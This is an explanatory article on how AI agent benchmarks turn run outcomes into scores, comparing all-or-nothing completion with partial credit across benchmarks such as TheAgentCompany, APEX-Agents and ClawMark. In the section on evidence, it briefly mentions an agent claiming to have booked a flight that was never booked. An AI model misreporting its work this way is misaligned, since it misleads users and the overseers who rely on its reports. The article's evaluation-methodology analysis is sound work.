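# Evaluators and metrics in AI agent benchmarks: deciding whether requirements are met, and adding up the results

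## What an evaluator decides and what a metric reports

An AI agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing and comparing AI agents, together with the programs and rules that turn each agent's work into scores. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets the model act. The model reads its instructions and proposes a next step. The software around it, the agent harness, carries out that step with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, then gives the model the result and prompts it for another step. This repeats until the model indicates that the work is finished or hits a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes clear that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The same model in a different harness is a different agent and may well score differently.

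A task is a piece of work with a starting situation, written instructions and conditions for success. A run is one attempt at a task. Language models don't do the same thing every time, so many benchmarks run each task more than once.

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), for example, simulates a software firm with a working file store, chat server, issue tracker and code repository. Language models play the colleagues, and the agent works through 175 tasks typical of such a firm. When a run ends, there is a changed file store, perhaps some chat messages, and a log of every action the agent took, but no score yet.

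Comparing agents on a benchmark involves deciding whether each requirement was met and then adding up the results. The benchmark's designers first split each task into requirements, which are conditions the result must meet, such as "the report is in the client's folder". For each requirement, an evaluator inspects what the run left behind and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The evaluator can be a program, a language model or a person. An aggregation rule, which is a formula, then combines the verdicts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into one number for the whole benchmark, called a metric.

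*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes evaluators, which "decide if a specific requirement was met", from metrics, which "summarise those decisions for comparison". An evaluator is the Python script that implements a task's acceptance criteria. It inspects the final state of the files, chats and issue tracker, and returns true or false for each requirement, which Milsom calls a "checkpoint". The metrics are the points earned on each task and the share of available points earned across all tasks, with the cost of the model calls and the number of steps as secondary metrics.

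Milsom built on TheAgentCompany, keeping its task layout and its practice of grading after the run, and added twelve tasks for a wealth manager's assistant. TheAgentCompany already distinguished evaluators from metrics, though it did not define them side by side. Xu, Song and colleagues describe its evaluators as programs that form part of each task and check whether the agent completed a checkpoint. A separate section on metrics gives four formulas: a full completion score, a partial completion score (which adds a bonus for finishing the task), the number of steps and the cost.

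It is useful to keep the evaluator and the metric separate because a badly chosen formula is much easier to fix than a wrong verdict. The verdicts are still on disk, so anyone can add them up again with a better formula, but changing the formula doesn't correct a wrong verdict.

### The Net Worth Snapshot, worked through

Milsom's simplest task, the Net Worth Snapshot, illustrates the whole process. A client's folder in OwnCloud, the file store, holds one file of assets and one of liabilities. The agent has to work out the client's net worth and leave a one-line text file in that folder. The agent sees the brief but not the checks. The evaluator is stored encrypted in the task's container, and a script decrypts and runs it only after the agent has stopped.

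| Check | Points | What the evaluator inspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs read | 1 | Evidence that the agent opened `assets.csv` and `liabilities.csv` in the client's folder |
| Totals right | 1 | The agent's figure, against one that the evaluator recomputes from the two files |
| File right | 2 | `net_worth_snapshot.txt`: correct folder, correct figure, the exact form `Net worth: £<value>`, no other text |

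Suppose the assets come to £620,000 and the liabilities to £240,000. An agent opens both files, correctly calculates £380,000, and writes "Net worth: £380,000 (assets minus liabilities)". The run passes "Inputs read" and "Totals right" but fails "File right" because the text in brackets is extra. A human client would probably still be happy with the answer.

Two aggregation rules now give two task scores. Point share is points earned divided by points available:

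(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 2/4 = 50%

Full completion counts the task only if every requirement passes, which amounts to multiplying the verdicts together:

1 × 1 × 0 = 0

In general, if *v* is the verdict on a requirement (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *w* is the points it carries, the point share of a task is Σ*wv* / Σ*w*, and full completion is the product of all the *v*. (Some of Milsom's tasks also have a rule that credits an early check when the final file is correct. It makes no difference here, since the final file is wrong.)

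Both numbers follow correctly from the same three verdicts. So does a third, the share of checks passed, which is 2 out of 3, or 67%. This is easy to confuse with the point share. The dissertation's results tables have a column labelled "% Checkpoints Passed" that actually holds point shares. Its fractions for the twelve wealth-management tasks are out of 49, but the appendix lists 42 checkpoints for those tasks, worth 49 points in total.

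None of the three numbers records why the agent failed. A point share of 50% on this task could come from an agent that did the sum correctly but added a stray bracket. To find the reason, someone has to go back to the verdicts, and possibly to the file.

One more aggregation gets from tasks to the benchmark. For full completion the usual choice is the mean. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives it as

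SuccessRate = (1/N) Σ *s*ᵢ

where N is the number of tasks and *s*ᵢ is the 1 or 0 that the evaluator returns for task *i*. In that formula the verdict covers the whole task at once, as if each task had a single requirement, and many benchmarks do work that way.

Point shares can be combined across tasks by pooling the points or by averaging each task's share. If the run above is combined with a perfect run on Milsom's Quarterly Metrics task, which carries six points, pooling gives (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 80%, and averaging gives (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. Milsom uses pooling, which gives more weight to tasks with more points, so the designer who assigned the points also set the weights of the tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Under full completion, the same two runs score 1 out of 2, or 50%.

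### Four kinds of check

Milsom sorts the checks into four types that recur across the tasks.

In a location and schema check, the evaluator tests whether a file exists at the expected path and has the required form. The Year-End Tax Summary, for example, must be a spreadsheet with exactly the columns Section, Item and Amount (£), no leftover placeholder text, and every amount to two decimal places.

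To check numeric correctness, the evaluator recomputes the answer from the source files and compares it with the agent's. Integers must match exactly. Other numbers get a tolerance, which Milsom gives as an absolute difference of one millionth or a relative difference of 1%. These allowances are very different, since 1% of a projected £400,000 pension is £4,000. The evaluator also strips currency signs and commas before comparing, and ignores the order of rows unless the task specifies one.

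For communication requirements, the agent has to send somebody a message. In the Emergency Fund task, it must tell a colleague over chat whether a person's savings cover six months of expenses, and give the ratio. Milsom checks this with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the chat and answers a yes-or-no question about it. An LLM judge doesn't quite fit the dissertation's definition of an evaluator as a deterministic script, and Milsom limits the exception to the content of messages.

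A *state change* requirement means the agent must change something in an application. For example, the Quarterly Metrics task starts with an open item in the issue tracker, and the evaluator queries the tracker to check whether the agent has marked it as done.

The "Inputs read" check from the Net Worth Snapshot fits none of the four headings. Reading a file changes nothing in the file store, so the evaluator has to look for evidence in the log of the agent's actions. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Milsom lists five headings, and the extra one is access to the inputs.

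The evidence an evaluator examines matters as much as the criteria it applies. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and an evaluator that reads only the announcement can pass that run. Milsom's evaluators therefore give priority to the state of the applications and use the log mainly as supporting evidence.

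The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) sorts 79 benchmarks by the object that determines final acceptance: an answer, an artifact such as a document or a program, the state of an application, or a whole workflow. CRMArena, for instance, has agents query a customer database but scores only the answer they submit. WorkBench compares the contents of five databases with what they should contain after the task, and counts any unwanted changes. An agent that gives the right answer but corrupts a record along the way would pass a benchmark like CRMArena and lose marks on one like WorkBench.

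A verdict can also be something other than pass or fail. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, uses a judge agent, which is a language model with tools for opening the files and applications itself. The judge checks one requirement per turn without seeing the reference answer, and it can find a requirement ambiguous. If no requirement fails outright but at least one is ambiguous, the run is "unresolved". When *ShellBench* adds up the results, it treats unresolved runs as not passing, so each counts as zero. Another benchmark could instead drop these runs from the count, which would make the denominator of its success rate smaller.

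### Cost and steps

Cost and step counts appear in the same results tables as success rates, but no evaluator has to decide anything to produce them. They come straight from the record of the run. Xu, Song and colleagues compute cost from tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for model use:

cost = prompt tokens × price per prompt token + completion tokens × price per completion token

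The model reads prompt tokens and writes completion tokens. A run that uses 40,000 prompt tokens at $2.50 per million and 2,000 completion tokens at $10 per million costs 10 cents plus 2 cents, or 12 cents. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the run met any requirements, so the cost is just as exact for a run that failed every check as for one that passed them all.

Cost and step counts depend on conventions. The cost formula assumes that the provider gives no discount for text the model has already read, so the actual cost is lower when the provider does discount it. Step counts are harder to compare, because benchmarks define a step differently. TheAgentCompany counts each call to the language model as a step, while Milsom counts the agent's actions. If a model requests two tool uses in a single reply, that could be one step under TheAgentCompany's definition and two under Milsom's,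 so comparing step counts across benchmarks requires checking how each one defines a step.

A designer can also turn a step count into a requirement. Anthropic's sample configuration for testing a customer-support agent has a list of graders (Anthropic's word for evaluators) and a list of tracked metrics. Both lists include the number of turns in the conversation, but the grader sets a limit of ten. A twelve-turn conversation is therefore recorded as 12 in the metrics and fails the grader, and only the failure can affect whether the agent passes the task.

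### The same division in software

Most people who run benchmarks score them with existing software, which handles the two jobs in separate pieces of code. One example is Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its manual, UK AISI's *Scoring* describes scoring as turning the raw output for each sample into a score, then aggregating the scores into metrics.

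Evaluators in Inspect are called scorers. UK AISI's *Scorers* lists the ready-made ones. Some look for the expected text in the model's output, some test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and some give the output to another model to grade. A scorer can also return a fraction instead of a pass or fail. One, for example, measures the word overlap between the answer and the target.

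Between scorers and metrics Inspect has a stage that the Net Worth example didn't need. If each task runs several times (Inspect's word for a repetition is "epoch"), something has to combine the repeated scores first. Inspect does this with a reducer, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists nine built-in kinds, five of which appear in the table below. Suppose an agent attempts one task five times, with the verdicts pass, pass, fail, pass, fail:

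| Reducer | What it computes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `mean` (the default) | Average of the five scores | 0.6 |
| `mode` | Most common score | 1 |
| `at_least_2` | 1 if two or more runs passed, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| `at_least_5` | 1 if five or more runs passed, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| `pass_at_2` | Chance that at least one of two runs passes | 0.9 |
| `pass_k_2` | Chance that both of two runs pass | 0.3 |

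The last two results come from counting pairs. Five runs make ten possible pairs, of which nine contain at least one pass and three contain two passes. Depending on the metric, the agent's score on this task can range from 0 to 1, even though the verdicts are the same.

The metric is calculated after the reducer has run. For example, `accuracy` averages the reduced scores over all the samples. A few metrics skip the reducer. With the `mode` reducer, `accuracy` is calculated from a single 1 for the task above, while `frequency`, which reports how often each score occurred, is calculated from all five scores and counts three passes and two fails. Both results can appear in the same log for the same runs.

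The separation between scores and metrics is clearest in Inspect's log files. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log stores the individual samples with their scores in one field, the aggregate results in another, and the token usage in a third. If a scorer made a mistake, someone can correct that score, with a note of who changed it and why, and Inspect recomputes the metrics without rerunning the agent. In a benchmark of 100 samples with 62 passes, correcting one false fail (a verdict of fail on a requirement that the agent met) raises the accuracy from 62% to 63% and leaves the logged token usage unchanged.

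Another open-source testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, has the same sequence under different names. Its *Scoring & Metrics* divides the work into three stages. "Score" compares each response with the reference answer. "Reduce" collapses repeated attempts at one question into one value. "Aggregate" combines the values for all the questions into a single number.

By default, Inspect averages the scores of all the repetitions, while lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first score. For the five runs above, Inspect would report 0.6 and lm-evaluation-harness would report 1. If someone asks lm-evaluation-harness for 64 repetitions and leaves the default alone, only one of the 64 answers is scored, unless they have also set up a filter that combines the answers before scoring.

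Xu, Du and colleagues make the same distinction for agent benchmarks as a whole. Their survey treats evaluation methods as ways to judge each task and performance metrics as ways to aggregate the judgments, and it covers cost, tokens and latency in a separate section. Most of the benchmarks in the survey fit the chain from requirement to metric, but some don't. GDPval, for example, has occupational experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and reports how often they rate the model's as better or as good. Their verdict is a preference between two pieces of work, so the result depends on which professional's work was used. E-Commerce Bench has an agent run a simulated shop for a year and reports the shop's total assets at the end, with no pass or fail at any point.

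### Names

Several benchmarks and guides use different terms for the same few things, as the table shows. The entries for GDP.pdf, Odysseys and Finance Agent v2, three benchmarks that use language models as judges, follow the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues.

| Benchmark or guide | One requirement | What decides | Every requirement met | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milsom | checkpoint | evaluator | resolved | % checkpoints passed |
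| Xu, Song and colleagues | checkpoint | evaluator | full completion score | partial completion score |
| *ShellBench* | criterion | judge agent | pass | none |
| Anthropic | assertion or check | grader | binary scoring | partial credit |
| GDP.pdf | criterion | LLM judge | strict all-pass rate | graded rubric score |
| Odysseys | rubric item | LLM judge | perfect rate | rubric average |
| Finance Agent v2 | check | jury of three models | all-pass | partial credit |

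Different words for one thing are a nuisance. One word for different things does more damage, and there are several of those.

Frameworks use the words "metric" and "task" in different ways. In an lm-evaluation-harness configuration file, the entry under `metric` can be an evaluator, such as `exact_match`, which compares one response with one reference answer. The formula that combines the results goes in a separate entry, `aggregation`. In Inspect, a "task" is the whole set of samples with its scorer, which elsewhere would be called the benchmark.

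The meaning of "evaluator" also varies between sources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. It uses "evaluator" for the organisation that carries out the tests and "grader" for whatever marks the answers. It calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes that other people call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. Its rubrics consist of scoring levels, each with its own criteria, whereas a rubric in *ShellBench* is a list of true-or-false statements.

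"Pass rate" is probably the easiest metric to misread. In *ShellBench*, a task passes only if every criterion is met. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that draw on several tool servers, uses a language model to check the final answer against a list of required facts, and passes the task if the answer covers at least 75% of them. An answer with three of its four required facts would pass in MCP-Atlas but fail under the *ShellBench* rule.

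## The case for counting only fully completed tasks

Many benchmark designers prefer full completion to partial credit. They argue that if a required piece is missing, the person who asked for the work can't use the result yet, however high the partial score.

The argument is strongest in APEX-Agents, a benchmark that Mercor released in January 2026. Mercor recruits experts to write tests and training data for AI developers. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. The tasks take place in 33 simulated projects, each with its own files, mail and calendars. The experts estimated that a typical task takes a professional one to two hours.

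In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) justify counting only fully completed tasks by saying that the criteria are "all must-haves". Experts wrote the criteria to fit this rule, including only what a client would need before calling the task complete. Each task has one to ten criteria, about four on average, and an LLM judge marks each one as met or not met.

Counting only fully completed tasks is only as sensible as the list of requirements. In the Net Worth Snapshot, a file that most clients would accept failed because of a few extra words in brackets, and a list with many requirements like that would produce many misleading zeros. Vidgen and colleagues tested their lists by giving 96 of the tasks to experts who hadn't worked on them and having the experts do them from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, the criteria or other details in 10% of these tasks,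 and applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark.

Harvey, a legal AI company, also counts only fully completed tasks. One of its tasks is to review the contracts in a fictional $458 million acquisition for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, argue that a report with eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". A missing risk could change the economics of the deal, or surface after it closes. The buyer also doesn't know which two risks are missing, so someone has to go through the contracts again to find them.

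### StrictPass: the old code must still work

A list of requirements usually covers what the client asked for but not the features that already existed. An agent can break the login page while adding a new feature and still pass if the tests check only the new feature.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, close this gap with a rule they call StrictPass. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 programming tasks in which a user makes a first request and then keeps extending it. The evaluator sorts the requirements into groups and tests all of them at the end:

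StrictPass = *b* × *z*₁ × *z*₂ × … × *z*ₘ

Here each *z* is the verdict on one group of requirements, and *b* is 1 if the software still passes the tests of its original behaviour. An agent that delivers every new feature but breaks an old one scores zero.

The practice of counting only fully completed tasks is older than FeatureLoop. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, has "fail-to-pass" tests that check the repair and "pass-to-pass" tests that check that what worked before still works. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* specifies that all of them must pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar rule to business workflows, where a run fails if it has any incorrect side effect.

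Agents break working features often enough for this to matter. In FeatureLoop, of the requirements that passed and that the evaluator retested at a later stage, 11.4% went on to fail. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first feature after a failure report, then introduced a crash while working on the second. It kept adding features for four more stages with the crash still in place, and finished with one of six requirement groups working.

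GPT-6 Astra had the highest StrictPass rate, 72.1% (44 of 61 tasks), when it received the requests in stages along with reports of what had failed. When it received the whole specification upfront and no reports, its rate was 59.0%.

### Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass^8

Full completion settles whether one run counts, but a benchmark also needs a rule for combining repeated runs. Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents eight times on each of the 480 tasks, which makes 30,720 runs. If an agent passes *c* out of *n* runs of a task, then for that task

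Pass@1 = *c* / *n*

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The Pass@k formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Pass^k from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations. When *k* equals the number of runs, there is nothing to choose, and *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) writes the three metrics simply as the mean, the maximum and the minimum of the results.

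Suppose an agent passes a task in six of its eight runs.

| *k* | Pass@k | Pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 27/28 = 96% | 15/28 = 54% |
| 4 | 100% | 15/70 = 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

Pass@1 is the chance that the agent succeeds when a client hands over the task once. Pass@8 suits a client who can run the task eight times and has a reliable way to spot a good result, such as a set of software tests. Without such a check, the client has eight reports, two of them wrong, and no way to tell which. Pass^8 suits a client who needs the agent to get it right every time, such as a company with thousands of customers asking for the same kind of refund.

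A simpler way to estimate Pass^k is to raise the observed pass rate to the power *k*, but this overstates Pass^k on average. For four runs, it gives 0.75⁴ = 32% instead of 21%. The corresponding shortcut for Pass@k gives an underestimate on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* includes both versions, so it is worth checking which one a benchmark uses.

In January, Gemini 3 Flash led APEX-Agents with a Pass@1 of 24.0%, a Pass@8 of 36.7% and a Pass^8 of 13.4%. If it had a 24% chance of passing each task, its Pass@8 would have been about 89% and its Pass^8 about 0.001%. The real numbers are much closer together because some tasks are harder for it than others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) models this by giving each task its own probability of success for a particular agent. Gemini 3 Flash passed roughly 64 of the 480 tasks on all eight attempts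 and roughly 304 on none, so chance affected its results on only about 112.

Running each task once would give a score of about 24% in either case. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only Pass@1, often from a single run.

The differences between tasks also affect the margin of error. Vidgen and colleagues used a task-level bootstrap. They drew 480 tasks at random from the 480, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for Gemini 3 Flash ran from 20.7% to 27.3%, or about 3.3 points either way. Treating its 3,840 runs as independent would give a margin of about 1.4 points, which is far too small, because a second run of the same task adds much less information than a new task. GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, and a significance test found no significant difference between it and Gemini 3 Flash, though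 both were clearly ahead of the other six agents.

Scores are now much higher. In late November 2026, the top three agents in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* were Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%, each with a margin of error of four to five points. Not all of the rise since January comes from better agents, because Mercor revised the tasks and replaced the judge in September, and now runs 240 tasks three times each. Agents still do worse when they must pass a task on every run. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most consistent agent on the revised tasks, GPT-6 Astra, passed 56.3% of them in all four runs.

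### What the rule does to verdicts

If a task has *k* requirements and an agent passes each one independently with probability *q*, the agent passes the whole task with probability *q*ᵏ.

| Chance of passing each requirement | 4 requirements | 10 requirements | 60 requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 66% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 55% |

Four requirements is about the average in APEX-Agents, and 60 is about the average in Harvey's public tasks. With ten requirements, going from 0.90 to 0.95 on each one raises the task score from 35% to 60%. As a rule of thumb, a 1% relative improvement per requirement raises the task score by about *k* percent, also in relative terms. (The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the evaluator, since one false fail is enough to sink a finished task.)

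Real results show this stretching. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) covers 120 of Harvey's non-public tasks. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16.3%. The gap between the two models was 1.7 points on criteria and 10.8 points on tasks.

But 27.1% is well above what the formula gives, which is only 0.963⁶⁰, or 10%, if these tasks are about as long as Harvey's public ones. This is probably because failures aren't independent. They tend to occur together in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failures for a given number of failed requirements.

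When ten requirements each pass in 90% of runs, as before, the rate of full completion depends on how their failures overlap. If all ten always fail together, perhaps because the program won't start, the agent completes the task 90% of the time. If every run misses exactly one requirement, with the misses spread evenly across the ten, it never completes the task. If the failures are independent, it completes the task about 35% of the time. For *k* requirements that each pass with probability *q*, the rate of full completion can be anywhere from 1 − *k*(1 − *q*), or zero if that is negative, up to *q*.

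Failures in FeatureLoop cluster in this way. Feng and colleagues traced 69 failed runs to code that no longer built or ran, and 65 of those met none of the final requirement groups. Across all 12 models, runs with staged requests and failure reports met an average of 76.1% of the groups. With about 3.4 groups per task, roughly 39% of runs would complete the task if each group were met independently, but 64.1% did. Some of the difference comes from variation in task difficulty, since 14 tasks were completed by every model and nine by none.

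Clumping also affects how much full completion rises when an agent improves. Suppose an agent crashes in 5% of runs, failing all ten requirements, and otherwise passes each one independently with probability 0.947. Its pass rate per requirement is 90%, and it completes 55% of tasks. Fixing the crash raises the pass rate per requirement to 94.7%, but raises full completion only to 58%. If all failures had been independent, the same rise per requirement would have taken full completion from 35% to 58%. So a small improvement in an agent can cause a large jump in its full-completion score, but doesn't always.

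### When nearly every agent scores zero

The main objection to counting only fully completed tasks is that the success rate stops distinguishing between agents when the tasks are too hard for them. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, found this problem with KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks with about 25 checks each. Agents research a subject on the live web and turn it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Six of the seven agent set-ups completed none of the tasks, and the seventh, Perplexity's Comet browser, completed three (2.7%). Gill and colleagues call the success rate "too coarse" on its own and add three partial scores that do distinguish between the agents.

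The power formula explains why this happens. If each task has 25 independent checks, an agent that improves from passing half of them to passing 80% would still finish, on average, fewer than one of 110 tasks, so its measured success rate would probably stay at zero. Two scores of zero out of 110 are also weak evidence that the agents are equally bad, because an agent with a true success rate of 2.7% would still have about a 5% chance of finishing nothing.

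Defenders of full completion can reply that zero is the correct score for a buyer who wants to hand over the whole job, because that buyer needs to know that none of those six set-ups produced a single finished piece of work. KNOWS itself has evidence for this reply, since one of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks and Gill and colleagues still describe it as "practically unusable".

This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to delegate a job at all, but it is less useful to someone who will review and repair the work anyway and wants to know which agent leaves less to repair.

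The objection also applies to fewer benchmarks than it might seem, because low scores are uninformative only when almost every model has one. On the Harvey tasks that Vals AI ran, 44 models scored between 1.7% and 27.1%. With 120 tasks, the standard error near the top is about four points, so the scores separate the best models from the worst, though neighbours on the list are hard to tell apart. Scores also vary on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs and must pass every test. Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 20.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 11.3%.

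The objection is stronger for developers, who need to know whether this week's version of an agent is closer to finishing a task than last week's, even if neither finishes. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by Pass@1 but also report the average percentage of criteria met, which they say may be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

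## The case for giving credit for each requirement met

Partial credit means scoring an agent on how many requirements it met, not only on whether it met all of them. The most obvious benefit is that it can show differences between agents that never finish a task. In KNOWS, six of the seven agent set-ups finished no tasks, but they passed between 13.6% and 46.7% of the checks on an average task. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 13.6% to 39.1% when Gill and colleagues gave it screenshots as well as a text description of each web page. Its success rate was zero both times, so measuring only full completion would have missed this improvement.

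*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) tests agents on repairing faults in server clusters. It similarly argues that, on a single run, an agent that detects, diagnoses and partly fixes an incident before running out of time shouldn't get the same zero as one that did nothing.

Checking requirements one by one also helps show what went wrong. Comet, the best agent in KNOWS, passed 83.2% of the checks that compare exact values but only 65.2% of those that measure where things sit on the page, so layout is probably a bigger problem for it than facts. These breakdowns need careful reading, because one mistake can fail dozens of checks. Comet did worst on checks of document structure, passing 60.8%, but 84 of its 124 failures there came from a single seed task in which it built a slide deck without the requested structure.

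Strictly speaking, this argument supports keeping the verdict on each requirement, and a benchmark that counts only finished tasks can publish those verdicts too. Partial credit puts some of that information into the score.

### Training on partial progress

Developers have another reason to want partial credit, which is that they can train agents on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. One common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

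advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the reward is all-or-nothing and every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of this in a group of *G* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate that with eight attempts per task, a model with a 5% success rate learns nothing from 66% of its groups, and one with a 1% success rate learns nothing from 92%.

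Their own reward is 1 for passing, plus 0.25 times a measure of progress that runs from 0 to 1, so failed attempts earn more the further they get. When they trained a small model this way, it solved two of their 18 computing and maths test tasks (11%) at least once in five attempts, compared with one (6%) under the all-or-nothing reward.

Other experiments disagree about how much this helps. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a reward for reaching milestones doubled the rate at which a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in machine-learning competitions, from 13.6% to 27.3%. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, found much less when they trained models of three sizes to plan trips under a list of constraints. These are the success rates on 1,000 test trips:

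| Model size | Before this training | Reward for success only | Reward with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

If the training trips were about as hard as the test trips, more than half of the smallest model's groups of eight should have been useless at the start, yet it learned as well from success alone as from partial credit. Partial credit may matter more when success is rarer than that. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) supports this with sets of puzzles where the all-or-nothing reward requires every answer to be right. The advantage of partial credit grew with the number of puzzles in a set.

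### TheAgentCompany's partial score

An agent can collect a lot of partial credit without finishing anything. Xu, Song and colleagues wanted TheAgentCompany to reward progress but still make finishing worth a lot, so they split the score in half:

partial score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

An unfinished run therefore scores half its point share, so its score is always below 50%. The Net Worth Snapshot run with the extra words in brackets had a point share of 50%, so its partial score would be 25%. On a ten-point task, the first nine points are together worth 45% and the last one is worth 55%.

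The formula is linear, so it also holds for averages over all the tasks:

mean partial score = ½ × mean point share + ½ × success rate

and rearranging gives

mean point share = 2 × mean partial score − success rate

This is useful because Xu, Song and colleagues' results table gives the partial score and the success rate but not the mean point share. The top agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones. It finished 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%, so its mean point share was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. All three numbers describe the same verdicts. Comparing the 39.3% with a plain point share from another benchmark would make Gemini look about nine points worse than it was.

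The 48.3% is an average over finished tasks, which count as 100%, and unfinished ones. On the unfinished tasks alone, Gemini earned (48.3 − 30.3) / (100 − 30.3), or about 26% of the points. Its lead over the next agent also depended on the metric, at 4.0 points on success rate, 2.9 on partial score and 1.8 on mean point share.

Hu and colleagues' training reward has the same form. Divided by its maximum of 1.25, it gives 80% of the weight to completion and 20% to progress, whereas TheAgentCompany gives 50% to each. Neither split seems to have a deep reason behind it.

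### ClawMark reports two numbers

*ClawMark* (April 2026) scores progress and completion separately. Its 100 tasks are office jobs that run over two to six simulated working days. Between days, the benchmark changes the agent's email, calendar, files, spreadsheets and knowledge base, sometimes without notifying the agent. In one task, the agent handles a fire-damage claim while new sensor logs arrive and someone overwrites a table of rates.

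The evaluators are 1,537 small Python programs called checkers. Each task has between 6 and 29 checkers, and each checker has a weight. The weighted score is the share of points the agent earned on each task, averaged over the 100 tasks. The success rate is the percentage of tasks on which every checker passed.

According to the paper, the weighted score rewards partial progress and suits ranking agents when some tasks have many more checkers than others. The success rate matters to someone who wants to hand a whole workflow to an agent, but one badly written checker can make it unreliable. The benchmark therefore always reports the success rate alongside the weighted score.

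In the table below, the last column follows from the other two by the same calculation as for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Weighted score | Success rate | Average share on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 14% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 9% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4% | 7% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2% | 8% | 65% |
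| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2% | 5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0% | 0% | 56% |

Each model ran the benchmark only once, so small gaps between scores don't mean much. But the agents clearly tended to get more than halfway through a task and rarely finished. Kimi K2.5 scored 56% without completing any tasks, though someone who saw only that score might expect it to have completed about half.

The checkers also helped to explain the failures, which gives a developer something more specific to fix than a success rate of 20% does. Across all seven models, 31.6% of the verdicts were fails, but the rate was 56.5% for noticing unannounced changes and 53.6% for writing results back to the right application. On the 73 tasks that last three days, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, when the first outside change arrives. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, dropped from 80.6% to 69.0%.

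### Pooling points or averaging tasks

*ClawMark* averages the tasks' point shares, while Milsom pools the points. The two can give very different results when tasks differ in size. Suppose an agent earns 10 out of 10 points on one task and 0 out of 2 on another:

pooled share = (10 + 0) / (10 + 2) = 83%

averaged share = (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

If the agent instead fails the big task and completes the small one, the pooled share falls to 17% and the averaged share stays at 50%. Under pooling, the ten-point task counts five times as much as the two-point one.

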